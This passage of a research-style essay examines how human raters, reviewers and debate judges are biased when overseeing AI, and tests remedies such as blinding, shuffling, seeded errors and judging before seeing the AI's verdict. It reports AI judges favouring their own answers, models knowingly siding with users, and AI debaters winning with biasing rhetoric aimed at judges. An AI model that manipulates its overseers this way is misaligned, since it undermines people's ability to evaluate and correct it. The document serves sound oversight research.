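A better test is to give the remedy to a random half of the raters and then have everyone judge pairs of answers that differ only in length. Suppose untrained raters choose the longer version 62% of the time. A rate of 50% among trained raters would mean the remedy had worked on these pairs, while 42% would mean it had created a new bias toward shorter answers. The test should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better, to check that trained raters still choose it.

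### Showing raters their own record

Showing raters a record of their choices may not be enough to persuade them that they are biased, because they can still explain each one. Experiments in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) suggest that presenting those choices as an algorithm's can help raters see the bias.

Morewedge describes the method in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings using relevant facts, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant feature, such as a photograph showing the driver's age or a name suggesting the host's race. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings. The researchers explained how the irrelevant feature might have affected the ratings and asked participants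 how much it had.

Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. In some of the experiments, the "algorithm's" ratings were the participant's own, so the difference could not have come from the ratings. The difference remained when participants could earn a bonus for judging the bias as another participant did, and it was largest among those with the largest blind spots. Participants saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other people, which suggests that labeling the ratings as an algorithm's made them judge their own decisions as an outsider would.

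Participants thought that legitimate features such as star ratings had influenced the algorithm's ratings no more than their own, so they weren't just more critical of algorithms in general. In the last experiment, they could also correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they believed the ratings were an algorithm's, and their corrections made the ratings less biased.

A developer could try something similar with raters without deceiving them. After a rater has judged a few hundred pairs of answers, the developer would train a simple model to predict that rater's choices and have it judge new pairs that differ only in length. The developer would show the rater the results, explain that length might have influenced the model, and ask the rater to estimate how much it did. The developer would wait for the estimate before telling the rater that the model had learned from the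 rater's own labels and inviting the rater to review some of them.

The model would need to learn from a single rater's choices, because an ordinary reward model combines many raters' choices and a rater shown its faults could blame the others. But one rater's labels may be too few to reveal a modest bias, and the model might make mistakes that the rater never made. Raters should therefore also see how often they themselves chose the longer answer.

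This extrapolates from ratings of drivers and holiday rentals, and Morewedge himself calls the work early-stage in Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*. In the correction experiment, people revised ratings they had already made, which doesn't show that they would rate the next batch more fairly. Raters who know how the exercise works may also stop seeing the model as separate from themselves.

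### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to remain aware of the possibility of automation bias. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, and to disregard or reverse its output.

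Under the Act, these requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations therefore need to check which date now applies to their system.

The experiments suggest that the clause about automation bias will achieve little if providers respond to it with a training slide or a banner. Ibrahim and colleagues' labels changed what people thought of a chatbot more clearly than how they acted on its advice. The clause about understanding the system's limits may be more useful if it leads providers to tell reviewers how often the system is wrong and in which kinds of cases. Providers could also check whether reviewers catch the system's errors, instead of asking whether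 they know about automation bias.

Article 14 relies less on awareness of bias for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. One can catch the other's mistake even if neither recognises their own bias, though both may be misled if they have already seen the system's answer.

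## Procedures that work without self-knowledge

Several procedures, including the two-person rule for biometric matches, work even when overseers are unaware of their own biases. They keep a source of bias from influencing the judgement or limit the damage it does.

Suppose a company is evaluating an AI tax adviser. Raters compare its answers with a rival's, red-teamers attack it, and tax lawyers review individual answers before clients receive them. The company can use such procedures at every stage, from writing the instructions to settling the last dispute.

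### Choosing the criteria and the judges

The company has to decide what makes an answer good before overseers read any answers, because overseers who decide while reading can adjust the standard to suit an answer they already like. For a question about home offices, the company could list what an answer must contain, such as the current rule and its main exception, and say whether extra explanation should count in its favour.

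People find it hard to settle all their criteria before they start grading. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, and that some criteria depend on the outputs they happen to see. One compromise is to let people revise the criteria on a trial batch, then freeze them. If the criteria have to change later, they regrade the earlier answers.

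*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes that experts write down which information matters, and that an AI then check whether each answer contains it. This saves the experts from reading hundreds of similar answers, and they set the standard before any AI score can influence them. But the AI may miss a point that is worded unusually, and an answer that contains every required fact can also contain a false one. The case for fixing criteria in advance still rests mostly on reasoning, not on trials showing that it reduces bias.

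Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited people online to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common rating for each sentence, from an average of 5.5 ratings, raised accuracy to 80.6%.

That gain is useful but small. If five such raters made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, since some sentences are harder for everyone, but it suggests that the raters shared many of their errors.

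Raters chosen for their differing views might share fewer errors. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2024) explain that combining judgements works best when the judges are accurate and diverse enough not to duplicate one another. The company could pair a tax lawyer with a small-business owner, or use past ratings to balance people who favour long answers with people who favour short ones. Selecting on rating habits is more direct than selecting on age or politics, which explain only part of why raters disagree. Jain and colleagues did not choose their raters this way, so their result supports using several raters but not this method of picking them. A larger panel costs more. Its majority can also outvote the one member who noticed a mistake, so the company should keep the individual ratings.

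### Hiding who wrote the answer

Blinding means withholding information that could bias the judge. The most obvious thing to withhold is the model's name, because people react to labels. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. Without labels, they chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time. With labels, they chose passages labelled as human-written more often, even when the label was false and an AI had written the passage. The effect was about as large when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

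*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found much the same with rephrased, summarised and persuasive texts. People couldn't tell which version a person had written, and slightly preferred the AI's. Once the texts were labelled, they tended to prefer the one marked "Human Generated", even when the label was wrong. These experiments compared people with AI, and a rater's feelings about two rival companies may be weaker or stronger, but hiding the names takes almost no effort.

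Blinding has worked in other fields. Hertwig and colleagues cite orchestras that raised their proportion of women by having musicians audition behind a screen. They also list three reasons, suggested by Greenwald and colleagues, why organisations rarely use blinding: people assume they can ignore biasing information, they fear losing the benefit of their experience, and organisations are slow to change. The first reason is close to the bias blind spot. A manager who believes that good raters can disregard a model's name will see no need to hide it.

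Other details can reveal hidden information. Hertwig and colleagues describe an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care without data on their race. It used past spending as a measure of illness, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. A rater might similarly recognise a model from the phrases it often uses or its frequent bullet points.

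Length, tone and style are a bigger problem, because they are part of the answer. Raters can see which answer is longer even if they don't know which model wrote it. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a protocol for AI judges that strips model-specific formatting and stylistic markers from the answers where possible. Stripping too much would leave judges rating text that users will never see. For length, tone and style, the company needs matched pairs to measure the bias, or a statistical correction afterwards.

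Hiding names can leave bias in place. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions. With names hidden, they favoured their own answers by 1.24 ranking places. Revealing the names reduced this by only 0.09 places, so the bias came mainly from something in the answers.

Blinding can also remove information that a judge needs. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of women awaiting trial, who reoffend less often than men with similar records. A risk score that ignores gender therefore overstates the danger these women pose. Similarly, a reviewer may need to know that the tax adviser often gets pensions wrong. The company can give the reviewer the error rate without revealing the brand name.

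### Shuffling the order

If raters tend to favour the answer they see first, a model that always appears first gains an unfair advantage. Randomising the order gives each model this advantage about equally often. Suppose a company's AI tax adviser wins 70% of comparisons when it appears first and 50% when it appears second. Its average over both orders is 60%, so always showing it first would raise the win rate the company reports by 10 percentage points, to 70%.

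Raters are still biased after randomisation, and some of their labels will be wrong, but the errors no longer favour one model. When everyone sees a pair of answers in the same order, the whole panel could make the same mistake and the majority vote would confirm it. If the company needs a reliable label for each pair, it can show half the panel one order and half the other. The protocol in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* draws a new order for each judge, which serves a similar purpose.

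Randomisation is cheap enough to use everywhere, although much of the case for it comes from outside AI, including the experiment with identical stockings.

### Judging before the AI does

A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may never form an independent opinion. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether asking reviewers for their opinion first would help. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half judged it afterwards.

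On the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first agreed with the witness statements, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. But when the people who had judged first then saw the AI's mistaken assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group when they had faced the same choice. This difference could be due to chance.

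Few people adopted the AI's view. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, 32 gave the right answer, and 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. Some of those who answered "medium" may have thought so from the start, but the AI's mistake seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites this experiment as evidence that people usually agree blindly with the AI, yet only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment.

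A second experiment with 260 people and nine clearer cases gave similar results. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses suggested innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18% on average, compared with 28% for those who had already seen it. After everyone had seen it, about 30% of each group were right on all three cases that the AI had got wrong.

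The company should therefore save the first judgement and record any revision separately. If only the final verdict counts, asking for an earlier one may achieve little. Judging first can also reduce accuracy when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who had seen the AI's correct assessments judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. The second experiment showed no clear difference of this kind.

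The same problem affects people who label data. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to sort quotations from community conversations by theme. Five people labelled each quotation, and some saw labels suggested by an AI. Without suggestions, the labels chosen by a majority included 40% of those GPT-4 had proposed. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

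This matters most when a developer uses the labels to grade the AI. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The themes were open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have improved the labels, but GPT-4 was partly being graded against its own answers. The annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but worked no faster.

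Other people's verdicts can have a similar effect, so panel members should also judge separately. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that when two doctors read the same X-ray, the software should hide the first diagnosis from the second doctor. In an experiment they describe, people looking for the shortest route between cities did better when they saw others' solutions every third round than when they saw them constantly. Red-teamers could likewise search alone and share what they find at intervals.

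### Releasing information in stages

Evaluators need some of the information that can bias them. A fingerprint examiner must eventually look at the suspect's print, but seeing it too early can change which details the examiner notices in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that found confirmation bias had an influence.

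The psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. As *Biased and Biasing* explains, the examiner starts with the evidence from the crime and only later sees material about the suspect. The FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

An expanded version covers other kinds of expert work. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. These criteria can conflict. An AI's verdict on a tax question may be both highly relevant and highly biasing, which is a reason to show it late. A lawyer reviewing the verdict could read the client's question, write a provisional answer, open the sources the AI cited, and then see its conclusion.

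*Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports an analysis by William Thompson that challenges the argument, made by critics of such restrictions, that context makes experts more accurate. If irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. There is better evidence for this problem than for the full unmasking procedure as a solution. A brief literature search found no experiment comparing examiners who followed the full procedure with examiners who saw everything at once.

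Jain and colleagues ran the closest test on AI outputs, varying how much of an AI fact-checker's work raters could see. They focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. The most useful version showed raters its search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%).

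Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The experiment supports withholding the verdict, but it didn't test showing the verdict later, because each group saw only one version.

The benefit also faded when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, perhaps through practice or because weaker raters had left. The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A company that adopts such a procedure should retest it as its raters change.

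### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people had to choose before seeing its suggestion, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

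When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in these three groups followed it 48% of the time, while people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately followed it 64% of the time. The three groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so cognitive forcing undid only part of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

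Cognitive forcing also made no difference to accuracy across all the questions, which was 57% with it and 56% without. The three designs did not differ detectably from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first works better than a short wait. People found the forcing designs more complex, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may like the most effective designs least.

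A more recent trial was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before deciding whether a draft was ready, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if one step changed, a third did both exercises, and the rest did neither.

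People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than people who considered a changed step. But none of the exercises clearly beat having no exercise, so the paper's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong. Its accuracy results are also hard to reconcile. The group that looked for assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but its odds of being right were lower than those of the group with no exercise in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to what had worked, since they thought considering a changed step was more helpful even though it produced the worst results.

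### Planting errors with known answers

The company can check whether its procedures are working by mixing seeded items, cases with known answers, into ordinary work. These can reveal bias without relying on anyone's self-assessment, though they don't prevent it. Easy items can catch someone who isn't reading, but they are unlikely to catch someone who defers to the AI on difficult cases. Schroeder and colleagues included questions on which nearly all annotators had agreed in an earlier exercise. The failure rate on these was 11.6% overall and did not change significantly when people saw AI suggestions, even though the suggestions greatly changed their other labels.

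Suppose the company plants one error in each of 40 tax answers. A reviewer marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, then sees an AI checker's verdict and gives a final decision. For this test, the checker wrongly approves all 40. The reviewer catches 26 errors before seeing its verdict and still objects to 17 of them afterwards.

| What happened | Errors | Share of the 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
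| The reviewer never caught the error | 14 | 35% |
| The reviewer caught it, then gave way to the AI | 9 | 22.5% |
| The reviewer caught it and kept the objection | 17 | 42.5% |

The final decisions alone would show 23 misses but not their causes. The reviewer made the first 14 before seeing any verdict to defer to, so those show a lack of skill or effort. The company could find out which by offering more time or a bonus. If the reviewer then catches more errors, effort was probably the problem. If not, the reviewer may need training, or the work may need a specialist.

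The other nine misses show deference. The reviewer had already found those errors, so a course in tax law would do little to help. The company could treat the reviewer's first judgement as official, or send any withdrawn objection to a colleague.

With so few items, these rates are uncertain. The reviewer withdrew objections to 9 of 26 errors, or 35%, after seeing the AI's verdict, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 54%. People also change their minds without any prompting, so the company should ask for a second decision on some answers without showing a verdict. If the reviewer withdraws three of 26 objections without seeing a verdict, perhaps six of the nine withdrawals were due to the AI. The test should include sound answers too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

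Seeded errors take time to write, and experts have to confirm that they are errors. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, especially if they are cruder than the AI's own mistakes. If they are much more common than real errors, they may also make reviewers unusually alert. The company must remove the seeded errors before any answer reaches a client.

The company could test red-teamers in a similar way, by building faults into a copy of the model and counting how many the team finds. A team that found 12 of 20 would have a detection rate of 60% for planted faults, but its rate for natural faults could be quite different.

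### Sending disputes to a second judge

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. The first person then does not have to either defer to the AI or defend their decision against it. Whoever settles the disagreement should not know which side the AI took, or they could defer to it.

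The procedure can be expensive, and it only catches errors that cause disagreement. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right 75% of the time, the reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 40:

$$100 \times (0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70) = 40.$$

Suppose the AI and the reviewer disagree on 40 of 100 cases. They agree on the other 60, and are both wrong on 7.5 of those. A second judge who sees only the disputes would miss these shared errors. If the second judge settles 80% of the disputes correctly, overall accuracy rises to 84.5%. The AI is right in 22.5 of the 40 disputes, so the second judge has to be right in more than 56% of them to do better than accepting all the AI's answers. If the AI and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, there will be fewer disputes and more hidden errors.

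Having people check only the cases on which the AI is unsure takes less human work. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdicts when its confidence was high and used the raters' majority verdict for the rest. This method was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and its accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could see the AI's evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones. The method also can't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

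### AI judges that can forget

A person who has seen a model's name can't unsee it. A developer can start an AI judge afresh and leave the name out.

Christian and Mazor (2026) showed in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* why this is better than telling a model to ignore something. They gave two models, both now old, 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared the answers each model gave when told the applicant's race and gender with those it gave when not told. In the table, zero would mean that the information made no difference, and each additional point multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

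| Instruction to the model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions partly reduced how much the models favoured particular groups, but they moved individual decisions further from what the models would have decided without the information. Letting a model see the answer of a blinded copy of itself worked much better. The models mostly adopted that answer and no longer significantly favoured any group.

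The models did not always adopt the blinded copy's answer when judging disputes between a user and someone else. GPT-4.1 adopted that answer 83% of the time when it sided with the user, and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly. Whatever the reason, a developer can avoid the problem by using the blinded copy's answer directly.

Rerunning an AI judge can't remove a bias triggered by the answer itself, such as the judge's preference for its own writing. AI judges can also be more suggestible than people. The 13 models in *The human-authorship halo* reacted more strongly to authorship labels than the human participants did. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores influence AI judges that can see them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues,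 2026) reports that adding a plausible but misleading hint to test questions cut GPT-5.5's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1%. AI judges therefore need the same blinding as people, though blinding is much easier to arrange for an AI.

### Matching procedures to overseers

The table below sorts the procedures by the kind of overseer they suit. "Tested" means people tried the procedure while judging AI outputs or the verdicts of a real or simulated AI, whether or not it helped.

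| Overseer | Tested on AI outputs | Borrowed from other fields, or still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Hiding who wrote each answer; hiding AI labels until the rater has decided; combining several raters' judgements | Random order; criteria fixed in advance; a panel chosen for differing views; seeded pairs of answers |
| Red-teamer | None of these procedures has a direct test | A written definition of failure; hiding whose model it is from the person who labels the results; searching alone and sharing at intervals; planted faults; a second judge for disputed failures |
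| Reviewer | Judging before the AI's verdict appears (more accurate at first, but the gain fades once people see a wrong verdict); seeing the AI's evidence without its verdict; cognitive forcing (mixed results) | Releasing information in stages; seeded errors that separate poor skill or effort from deference; a second judge for disputes |

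## Judging a debate between AI systems

Blinding, shuffling and similar procedures limit what can mislead an overseer, but they don't help someone who lacks the knowledge to tell whether an answer is right. Debate is a form of scalable oversight meant for that situation. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which won. If one system says a client's home office is tax-deductible, the other might point to an exception in the statute. The judge can then check the exception without having known where to look.

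### Why truth is supposed to win

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains how developers could use debate to train AI systems. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both debaters to win and don't reward honesty directly. The method therefore depends on the hypothesis that people find arguments for true answers the most convincing.

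Debate may favor the honest side because a lie has to fit with everything the judge can check. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the two debaters can see. One debater lies to the judge about which animal it is. Both can draw rectangles on the picture and say what is inside them, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. In one example, the liar describes a dog's floppy ear as a cat's pointed one. The honest debater replies that part of the head would then be visible at a spot where there are only bricks. The liar says the ear is poking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater then points to a place where there would have to be an edge, and the liar gives up. Each lie led to a narrower claim that was easier to check. When people played the game informally, the honest debater usually won, though Irving and Askell were wary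 of reading much into this.

Irving and Askell worried about how a judge's biases would affect debate. Debate could remove a bias if judges are willing to correct it once somebody points it out. But judges who readily accept evidence for what they already believe would reward debaters for supplying misleading evidence. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves the judgements of people above some threshold of ability and worsens the judgements of people below it, but they called this only an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

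Biases that judges don't notice are a particular problem, because a debater can correct only the mistakes it knows about. A layperson judging an informal debate between experts on theoretical computer science misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert never corrected the misunderstanding because the judge hadn't revealed it. Irving and Askell solved this in their next debate by letting a judge ask questions, but judges can't ask about a bias they are unaware of.

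Some biases might cancel out, since both debaters can use jargon or talk at length. But a judge's prior belief helps only the debater arguing for it. For example, a judge convinced that home offices are always deductible will favour that answer whichever debater defends it.

### Evidence that debate helps people

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned. That answer is wrong about half the time.

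In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that the debaters could read but they couldn't. When the debaters and advisers were human, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. When they were AI systems, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell apart. The AI advisers of the time were much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them.

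Results for AI debaters were better the next year. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Those judges also answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see.

Both results depend partly on that arrangement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, so debaters may have helped mostly by finding the relevant passages. Elasky and colleagues also point out that an adviser forced to defend an answer it would not endorse can be an artificially weak rival. An AI in ordinary use gives the answer it thinks best and may be right much more than half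 the time, so beating an assigned adviser doesn't show that debate beats accepting an AI's answer.

Rahman and colleagues studied people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The judges gave an answer, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The researchers ran 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with an adviser.

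| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. This is why the paper describes the benefit of debate as largest for mainstream judges, who ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with an adviser. The sceptics' advantage was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

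Debate seems to have helped largely by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser. Judges still overestimated how often they were right. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, and 0.335 after hearing an adviser.

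In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In five experiments with 507 people, judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after getting help from AI. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

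The debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the group's true accuracy after the debate could be from about 47% to 68%. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Given both groups' results, a real benefit is likely, but people were still wrong about two times in five.

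Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts and gave confident votes more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### When one side uses biasing rhetoric

The debaters in these experiments mostly argued from evidence, but a system trained to win might learn to exploit its judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether this would work on people. Each of 369 judges read one of 68 AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges did not see the story, and they earned a small bonus for choosing correctly.

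In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used rhetoric aimed at one of four biases: anchoring, overlooking logical fallacies, trusting jargon or preferring wordy arguments. The truthful side did so in half of these debates. The other four debates contained no such rhetoric.

The rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate types ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness. None was statistically significant on its own, which is unsurprising with only about 75 judges per type. The experiment is good evidence that this sort of rhetoric can sway people, but it doesn't show which types do.

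The average also hides an odd pattern. Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used rhetoric and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. The 8.6 points are half of that difference:

$$\frac{66.9 - 49.7}{2} = 8.6.$$

In the clean debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with those debates, rhetoric made judges about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the second speaker when that speaker used it, but no more likely to choose the first speaker. Only 72 people judged clean debates, so some of this difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every debater who uses rhetoric gains 8.6 points.

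Judges identified the culprit about half the time, no better than chance, both overall and in the debates without rhetoric. The stories were hard, and the researchers had chosen innocent suspects whom earlier readers tended to think guilty. Because both truthful and mistaken debaters used rhetoric, it had little effect on average accuracy. It would do more harm if mistaken debaters used it more often.

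Liu and colleagues selected the rhetoric for its potential to sway judges, and did not test whether debaters would learn to use it on their own. They also never gave it to both sides of the same debate, so the experiment can't show whether its effects would cancel out.

They also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the clean debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the truthful side spoke first in the two easiest stories.

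Running every debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the story. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the debaters' arguments and had each debater write without seeing the other's latest contribution. They cite earlier evidence that judges can favour the second speaker, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite.

### Whether noticing the rhetoric helped

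After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed any biased debating, which side it came from, and what kind it was.

| Rhetoric used | Judges | Reported any bias | Named the right side | Also named the right type |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 72 | 49% | – | – |
| Anchoring | 74 | 57% | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 54% | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | 75 | 49% | 28% | 8% |
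| Wordiness | 72 | 61% | 35% | 21% |
| Any of the four | 297 | 55% | 30% | 11% |

Judges reported bias nearly as often in clean debates (49%) as in manipulated ones (55%), and the difference could be due to chance. These reports were therefore almost no help in telling whether a debate contained the rhetoric. Failing to spot rhetoric is also different from failing to notice its influence. A judge might miss the jargon and be unaffected by it, or spot it and wrongly believe it made no difference.

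The 88 judges who correctly identified the side using rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that these judges may have discounted the rhetoric because they recognised it. If so, people who learn to spot rhetoric can resist it.

But the judges had already given their verdicts when they answered, and may simply have called the side they rejected biased. Suppose that 100 judges can't detect rhetoric, and 60 of them choose the side using it. When asked which side was biased, all of them name one, and 60% name the side they voted against. The side using rhetoric is then named by 24 of the 60 judges who chose it and 24 of the 40 who rejected it. So 48 judges appear to have detected the rhetoric, and only half of them chose the side using it. Of the other 52, 36 chose that side, or 69%. Judges who noticed nothing could therefore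 produce a larger gap than the one observed.

Judges who correctly named the side using rhetoric were no better than the others at identifying the culprit (52% correct versus 51%), which shows that spotting rhetoric is no substitute for evaluating the evidence. The result doesn't settle whether these judges had really detected the rhetoric, because discounting it would help when the side using it was wrong and hurt when that side was right.

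In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of the judges, before they decide, which side is using rhetoric. If those judges favored that side less often than the other judges did, awareness would be the cause. To measure detection separately, researchers could ask people who haven't judged the debate to identify which side is using rhetoric.

Other results from the experiment give little reason to rely on judges' self-knowledge. Judges who said they were more familiar with the type of rhetoric in their debate were no less likely to choose the side using it. The judges most confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found that their judges were right about 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Confidence may be informative on some questions and misleading on others,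 so a developer should check whether it predicts accuracy on cases with known answers before giving confident judges more weight.

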